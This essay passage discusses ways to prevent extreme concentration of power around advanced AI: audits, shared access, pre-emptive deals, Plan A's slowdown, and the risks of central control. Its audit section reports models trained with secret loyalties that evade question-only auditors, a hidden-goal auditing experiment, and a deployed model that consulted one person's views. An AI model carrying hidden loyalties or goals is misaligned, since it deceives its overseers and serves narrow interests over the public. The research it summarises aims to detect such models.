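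Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice, but they are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable. Relying on a single ruler to prevent threats would be risky, because a cruel ruler could do the same harm without making any demands, and rivals for the position would have strong reasons to threaten one another while competing for it.

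### Preventing extreme concentration as the main aim

If concentration is usually bad, the best use of any influence over the powerful may be to keep them from gaining more power. This aim requires less foresight than most, because people can want several groups to have a say in the society of 2200 without knowing what the ideal one looks like. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most powerful people, who would otherwise risk losing to a rival. The field is also tiny. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, only one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

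Shared interests don't guarantee success, though, because a would-be dictator has to succeed only once. With a 1% chance of a successful attempt each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%. Work on the problem could also backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by starting a scramble in which each side grabs power because it expects the others to. A measure against one danger can also worsen another. Government oversight, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it may make it easier for officials to do so.

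These are good reasons to think the aim is worthwhile and neglected, but not that it is the most tractable one, which depends on whether the specific proposals would work.

### Audits and shared access

MacAskill's essay suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and tightening security so that even senior executives can't secretly alter a model. Auditors would then check for secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss if they can only ask the model questions. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

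Auditors do better with more access to a model. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams to find it. The teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found the goal, while the team that could only query the model did not.

The auditors also have to work for the right people. In the United States, every body that can now do this belongs to the executive branch, which has good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also controls export licences and large contracts, so a company might bias its models in the president's favour without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to set up its own technical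 team. The drawback is that more people would have access to the model weights, which are the main target for thieves.

*Total research transparency would be nice* considers a further step, publishing how companies train their models, which would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay expects the world to settle for more limited transparency, based on outside auditors.

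Sharing access to AI is a second kind of protection. 80,000 Hours suggests giving the public the most advanced capabilities wherever this is safe, and giving the dangerous ones to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Armies could buy AI from more than one supplier, but this would help against a coup only if the systems that stayed loyal actively resisted it.

Countries could share access too. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold important parts of the chip supply chain, so they will have bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill suggests that other democracies strengthen their position by building data centres and the most advanced chip factories. He acknowledges that such measures could intensify an arms race. Wide access also helps criminals, as Epoch AI showed when it used an open-weight model to build working attacks on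 Firefox.

### Deals made before anyone has won

Rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one unit, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

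Suppose each country values resources by order of magnitude, so that going from 10 to 100 units matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of ending up with either 10,000 units or 1 is then worth the same to each country as 100 units for certain (the square root of 10,000 × 1). A deal to split the resources evenly would give each country about 5,000 units, fifty times as much. But a country with a 95% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and would reject an even split. The best time to make a deal is therefore early, when the odds are close.

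This result depends on how the countries value resources. A country that valued the last unit as highly as the first would think the gamble and the deal almost equally good.

An agreement between two superpowers would be harder to enforce than to reach, because no court has authority over them and whichever became confident of winning would be tempted to break it. The Forethought paper suggests that both could grow at the same pace and watch each other closely, so that neither could win by a single act of cheating. Nuclear treaties worked somewhat like this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. An essay in Lawfare proposes that the two countries obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power and remove the incentive for the losing side to attack before the race ends.

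Early deals also commit people before they understand what they are giving away. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake, requiring people to prove they understand the terms, and letting them cancel clearly misconceived deals.

MacAskill prefers commitments that expire. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The drawback is that everyone may spend heavily on gaining influence just before each renewal.

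### Slowing the intelligence explosion

A slower intelligence explosion would give institutions more time to respond to other developments, but if one country slows down, its rival can overtake it. MacAskill is more hopeful than this suggests, because political leaders have done well under the present order and could lose power in an economy that doubled every six months. The US and China might therefore both prefer to go slower. Each would probably also find out if the other cheated, which makes it easier to keep cooperating.

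The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They would raise the permitted level of AI ability together, and everyone in the world could use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

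The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In that respect, it would use slower AI development to prevent concentration.

The delay can't last indefinitely. The project estimates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Treaties also break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. And delay postpones the cures and other benefits that better AI might bring.

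### When safety measures concentrate power

Somebody has to enforce a pause. *AI 2040* would make nearly all of the world's advanced computing visible to two governments and let them decide how capable AI may become. Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Overcoming Bias) that such controls would have to keep expanding. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year, so thousands of organisations will soon be able to afford a job that only a few companies can afford today. To keep restricting AI of a given ability, regulators would have to monitor all of them, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

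Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that ordinary devices are very bad at training frontier models. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Governments could therefore monitor specialised chips and leave phones alone. This answers Hanson for now, but the answer will weaken over time. If the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability fell tenfold a year, 0.05% to 0.1% of the world's devices would be enough after two years. Plan A's supporters accept that the plan has to finish before this becomes a serious problem.

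*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit when the governments disagree, other than threatening to destroy each other's chips. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan also overlooks how AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China even if China never led the world. In the comments on the first piece, a defender of the plan answered that surveillance and abuse of power would be worse under most of the alternatives, which would leave fewer companies and countries with frontier AI and let the public see much less of what they were doing.

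That comparison seems right if the race ends with one winner, but it is less convincing if several companies stay close together, as they have so far.

A central project raises the same problem more sharply. Forethought expects it to concentrate power because it would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and would work more closely with the president than several companies could. Its founders could write in safeguards, such as letting many companies sell access to its models. But a government monopoly would offer good products only while that policy lasted, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell them to survive. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do more harm than good.

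One way MacAskill suggests to slow AI development is for the leading country to get far enough ahead that it can pause without being overtaken, but the same lead would help it dominate everyone else. He therefore favours versions in which several companies share power inside the leading country, a coalition of democracies holds the lead, or the whole world takes part. All of these are harder to arrange than a simple monopoly, and a coalition that needed unanimous agreement might be too slow to use its lead.

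### Whether a small group should try to steer

Even if a few well-meaning people could steer the future by influencing a few decision-makers, it isn't clear that they should, because billions of others would have to live with the results without having been asked. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) compares democracy with open science and argues that both get their legitimacy and their progress from broad participation.

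MacAskill takes this seriously in his discussion of "empowering responsible actors", which means helping thoughtful and public-spirited people into positions of power. People who pursue widely shared aims find allies, while those who seek a bigger share for their own values make enemies. Someone who did not know which side they would be on would want everyone to increase the total benefit instead of fighting over how to divide it. People who seek power should also doubt themselves, because power may change what they want or surround them with flatterers, and noble motives they sincerely believe they have may disappear once they gain it.

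*Convergence and Compromise* adds that seeking power for oneself may not even be effective. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people who reflect carefully tend to agree, the same person could achieve more by slightly improving everyone's chances of surviving and choosing well.

One reply is that refusing to influence the powerful leaves the decision to companies, officials and whoever else has access, rather than to the public. Many admired movements also started small. Twelve people founded the British campaign against the slave trade without a mandate from anyone, and the enslaved people whose lives were at stake could not vote.

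The twelve's methods matter, though. They published their evidence, collected signatures and asked Parliament to pass a law, so their opponents could answer them and a later Parliament could have reversed the decision. MacAskill similarly favours gaining influence in ways that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. Private advice to a ruler fails this test because nobody else can correct it, and the problem is worse if the ruler can make the result permanent.

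Advice to share power is easier to defend than advice about how to use it, because the people who gain a share can later reject the adviser's other opinions. It still isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide who gets a share. An even split between the United States and China would prevent a single ruler, but it would give no share to the about 6.5 billion people who live in other countries.
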